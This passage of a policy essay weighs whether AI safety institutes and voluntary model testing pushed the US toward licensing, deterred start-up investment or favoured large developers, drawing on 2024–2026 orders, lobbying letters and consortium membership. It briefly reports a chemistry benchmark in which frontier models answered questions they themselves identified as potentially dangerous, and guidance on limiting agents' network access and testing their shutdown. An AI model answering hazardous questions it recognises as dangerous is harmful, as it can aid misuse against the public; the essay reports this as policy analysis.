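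New capabilities explain the June order better than the center's testing does. Mondaq traces the change in Trump's policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The drafting also suggests that the center's work didn't lead to the order. BGR found that the May draft left the commerce secretary out of the group that agencies had to consult, and that the White House added him only in the signed version.

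The institute probably influenced the form of the order. Its 2024 agreements had shown that developers would give the government confidential access to unreleased models, and the order's voluntary system relies on much the same access. Without that experience, officials might have doubted that a voluntary system could work and either given up on new controls, as the critics would have liked, or made them compulsory.

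Critics are therefore right that a voluntary practice can become a template for something stronger, and Gottheimer's bill is good evidence of it. But they haven't shown that voluntary testing created the demand for something stronger. That demand came from fear of hacking, which would have reached Congress through company announcements and news of attacks even if no government body had tested anything.

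### Could a trusted tester make licensing less likely?

Voluntary testing could plausibly protect developers from licensing. A government that knows what a model can do has less reason to ban it as a precaution. If a trusted tester finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, officials can tell the public that the problem is under control. Without such a tester, they may have to choose between doing nothing and shutting the model down, and after a frightening incident they will want to act.

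The events of June and July 2026 give this argument some support. The White House sidelined the center, then restricted models through an export order and a request to OpenAI. Gold reported that this haphazard approach led to widespread calls from the AI industry for more consistent regulation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the chaotic response to Mythos had also increased interest in a more consistent regime. He expects long quiet periods to end suddenly when an accident or a new capability scares people. A respected tester can't prevent every scare, but it could help lawmakers respond in proportion to the actual danger.

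The British case also supports the argument, since Britain has the stronger testing body and no licensing law. But it is only one country, and its government had other reasons not to pass such a law, including its wish to attract AI investment.

Testing can also increase the demand for licensing by finding dangers that nobody had noticed. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks would be useful to legislators who want compulsory controls. A tester that hid such results to prevent regulation would soon lose the trust that the argument depends on.

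Congress could reduce the risk that voluntary testing turns into licensing by putting a limit like the one in section 3(c) into the law that makes the center permanent. A president can quickly withdraw an executive order, but a statute barring the center from licensing models would stay in force until Congress changed it.

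## Have the institutes discouraged innovation or favoured large companies?

A licensing rule can affect companies before anyone passes it, because investors plan around the rules they expect. Critics can therefore argue that voluntary testing discourages innovation even if it never leads to licensing, provided start-ups and their backers hold back for fear that it will. Many of the same critics also complain that government tests and standards could put smaller companies at a disadvantage, because large companies can spare staff for the tests and help to write the standards.

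There is little direct evidence that the institutes have discouraged innovation or favoured large companies. The second claim has more support, though partly for a reason its proponents rarely give.

### How uncertainty could deter investment

Free-market scholars such as Adam Thierer have long argued that people try fewer new things when they expect to need an official's approval. Ted Cruz made a similar argument in the July 2024 committee debate, warning in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee that overly broad regulation would end up "driving real innovation across the Pacific to China". David Sacks's June 2026 warning about overzealous testing was also partly about innovation, according to the Hindustan Times.

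The fear of a rule could stop a project. Suppose a start-up must spend $50m to train a model that will earn $60m under present rules, but only $20m if Congress later requires costly approvals. If investors put the probability of such a law at *p*, they expect earnings of 60 − 40*p* million dollars, so the project is worth funding only if *p* is below 25%. An institute that raised their estimate from 20% to 30% would stop the project, even if Congress never passed the law. But an institute whose testing was trusted could make such a law look less likely, and so make the project worth funding. We therefore can't tell from this argument alone whether institutes discourage or encourage investment.

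Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry about future rules because they can't recall a model or add safeguards to copies already downloaded. A later law that held them responsible for misuse could therefore cost them more than it would cost a company that runs its model on its own servers.

Cruz gave no estimate of lost investment in his statement. The institute's supporters cited a December 2023 survey by the Bipartisan Policy Center and Morning Consult, in which half of small businesses regarded uncertainty over regulation as a barrier to adopting AI. The supporters argued that the institute would help by giving businesses voluntary standards to follow. But the survey was about using AI rather than building it, and the institute was only a month old, so few owners could have had an opinion about it.

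### Investment and entry since 2023

Investment in AI has risen steeply since governments founded the institutes, which makes it hard to believe that the institutes did great damage. The rise doesn't disprove the charge that they discouraged innovation, because investors were responding mainly to better models and growing sales, and investment might have risen even more without the institutes.

A study would need a good comparison group, which is hard to find. Researchers could compare start-up funding before and after President Trump repealed Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, but DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day and changed many investors' minds about what it costs to compete. They could also compare companies just above and below the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but very few companies were near it.

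New developers have kept appearing. Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models* reports that Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, with open weights, in July 2026. Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra was gaining users, and the start-up Reflection AI planned to release its first model later that year. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Riley's (2026) *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*.

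Fear of the institute evidently didn't stop open releases, but it may have prevented some. Such cases would be hard to detect, because a founder who decides not to start a company usually leaves no public record of the decision.

By 2026, the White House's testing framework gave developers more reason for uncertainty than the center's voluntary tests did. The White House kept the framework secret and didn't say when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Investors can't estimate the cost of a test without knowing what it measures or when it begins.

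### The cost of a test

The argument that regulation favours large companies is older than the institutes. In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in start-ups, wrote that some AI executives stood to profit from rules that would protect a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. Cruz called this "regulatory capture" a year later and predicted that Congress would protect "large, powerful, incumbent companies from competition" and enrich consultants and contractors.

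Testing creates some work that doesn't shrink with the size of the company. For the ChatGPT Agent tests, for example, OpenAI's staff spent time on meetings and repairs. If such work occupied three people full time, it would take up 0.1% of the staff at a company with 3,000 employees and 10% at a company with 30.

But a start-up can avoid the cost of a voluntary test by declining it. Even a large company could decline. Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* described Meta in June 2026 as the only major American developer that had not volunteered its models for review. Meta had launched Muse Spark two months earlier without doing so. Officials were emailing the company to ask for its models, and Meta said it hoped to sign an agreement soon. A small company might find such emails harder to ignore, though officials have less reason to send it any.

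Only five companies were known to have US testing agreements by then, mainly because few companies build frontier models. The short list also suggests a form of favouritism unrelated to the burden of tests. Experts probe these companies' products for weaknesses at public expense, while a start-up that wants the same service will usually have to hire a private firm because the center is too small to offer it to everyone.

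Critics of subsidies to big business could object more strongly than they do to the government testing large companies' models. The government can reply that it learns about dangerous capabilities in return. Start-ups that build products on a large company's model also benefit when testers have found its flaws first.

### Sacks and the "duopoly"

Sacks has called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly at least twice, but he wasn't mainly criticising the center either time. In July 2026, he used the term while objecting to proposals to restrict Chinese AI models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. He thought the restrictions would mainly serve the two companies by eliminating open-source competition.

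Such restrictions could hurt start-ups badly. According to the same story, some Chinese models cost 18 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with about $4 for similar American ones. The start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars.

The center may play a part in this, because anyone who wants a ban can cite its reports on security flaws in Chinese models. But the story attributes the proposals to the wider Commerce Department, the NSA, the national cyber director's office and the White House, and mentions no recommendation from the center. Officials who feared the proposals would stifle innovation had blocked them before Kimi K3 revived the argument.

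Sacks's September post, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces in full, deals more directly with testing. He told Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to slow down if they thought they should, without asking for a cartel or a regulatory approval process. He also told them to "stop pretending" that they needed evaluators to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. He named one evaluator, METR, and described it as intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff.

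He makes a good point about weaker competitors. A company whose models are far behind the leaders adds little new danger, so making it pay for the same tests would protect the leaders without making anyone much safer. The center's voluntary agreements don't impose that requirement. His argument works better against a compulsory system run by private evaluators.

"Duopoly" is also too strong. Straight Arrow News reported that Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of weekly American use on OpenRouter since February, up from an average of 11% the year before. OpenRouter lets developers switch easily between models, so its customers probably try cheap alternatives more often than other developers do. Still, two companies that controlled the market wouldn't be losing customers this way. The computing power a leading model needs also explains the two companies' lead more simply than anything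 the institutes have done.

### Who belonged to the consortium

The institute's consortium of research partners gave companies a formal way to influence its methods. NIST received more than 600 letters of interest, and the consortium started with over 200 members in February 2024. The first list, published by NIST (2024), included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, but also small AI companies such as Leela AI, universities, civil rights groups and a seed company called Beck's Superior Hybrids. Several open-source developers were also members, including Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Free Software Foundation.

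Large companies were therefore not the consortium's only members. They may still have had more influence, because a company that can assign several engineers to a working group will shape the group's drafts more than a founder who joins an occasional call. One of the consortium's current groups writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards that then go to private standards bodies.

Open-source developers seem to have become less well represented since then. On the member list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta remain, and xAI has joined under its new name, SpaceXAI. Hugging Face, EleutherAI, the Free Software Foundation and the Allen Institute for AI are missing, though the Linux Foundation's AI group is still there. This is most likely because NIST required existing members to sign an amended agreement when it renamed the consortium in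 May, and some may have declined or not yet signed. NIST still accepts applications from any organisation with relevant skills and has set no deadline.

The membership rules have mixed effects on competition. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their role only in a set statement, which includes a line that NIST does not endorse any product, so a large company can't advertise its membership as a seal of approval. But NIST also forbids other public statements about the consortium and asks members to submit opinion articles for clearance. A small company with a complaint might keep quiet, so the lack of public complaints is weak evidence that members are satisfied.

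### Why companies lobbied for the institutes

Technology companies campaigned to make the US institute permanent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* publicised a letter from more than 45 organisations in July 2024. Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies endorsing the Senate bill that week. In October, ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an AI policy group, led a second letter with more than 60 signers. They and the other signers told congressional leaders that other countries might write the rules if there were no American institute.

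Many of the same companies wanted less regulation elsewhere. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* lists Microsoft, Meta and ITI as backers of Cruz's 2025 plan to let companies seek exemptions from federal rules.

| Company | Signed the October 2024 letter for the institute | Backed Cruz's 2025 framework | US testing agreement by June 2026 | In the consortium, October 2026 |
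|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | None known | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Yes | No | None known | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No | Yes | Not a developer | No |

Cruz expected large companies to applaud a new bureaucracy, and they did. But they would also have applauded a useful free service, so their endorsements don't show which they thought they were getting. OpenAI's effort to save the center in June 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with leading companies, though a critic may see those relationships as the problem.

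Smaller organisations supported the institute, which counts against the idea that it was a plot by incumbents. Cohere, Clarifai, Leela AI and EleutherAI signed the October letter, as did the start-up investors SV Angel and A.Capital. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank known for opposing heavy technology regulation, also expressed support in its *Letter in Support of the “The Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024). Investors were divided, since Andreessen Horowitz did not sign.

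A developer's size does not always predict whether it supports testing. In November 2026, the smaller developers Mistral and Cohere signed an international declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, agreeing to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta had not signed, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

The terms companies request in private would be better evidence than their endorsements. A company that wanted protection from rivals would ask Congress to make them take tests they could barely afford, or to let the existing partners write the standards, whereas one that wanted the service would support exemptions for small developers and money for the center to test their models. Its attitude to publication would also be evidence, because an incumbent that wants easy approval has no reason to want unflattering reports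 on its own models to resume.

On the public record, most of these companies seem to want a predictable government that rarely compels them to do anything. That would explain why Microsoft and Meta backed both the institute and Cruz's exemptions. This preference is self-interested, but satisfying it doesn't require harming smaller competitors. OpenAI's June plan deserves more suspicion for proposing that the center certify private evaluators. If customers began to insist on certified tests, start-ups would have to pay for them.

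### What developers gain

Companies say that testing improves their products. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton says in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that testing helps the company learn whether its systems work as intended and prepare for criminal misuse. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI. OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT Agent is a more specific example, though only the British testers found weaknesses before customers were exposed to them.

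Shared methods could help companies that never sign a testing agreement. DualChem, the chemistry test that Scale AI made with the center, has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop reports that Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. Any developer could use that finding when deciding what its model should refuse. But Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't be trained on them, and a small developer would presumably need Scale's help to run the test.

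The center's incident guidance is easier to use. The center published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on 16 October 2026, after consortium members commented on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise developers to restrict an AI agent's network access, plan how to shut it down and check that the shutdown works before restarting it. A start-up can follow much of this without paying anyone for advice. Hiring independent auditors, which the guidance also recommends, is more expensive, but the guidance is meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and few of those are small.

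A single point of contact in government should also matter most to companies without lobbyists, because they can't easily find out which of a dozen offices to call. The center has had that job since 2025, but in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also had to deal with cabinet secretaries and several White House offices. Start-ups have less access to those officials. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that met Trump's AI task force to discuss the September accord.
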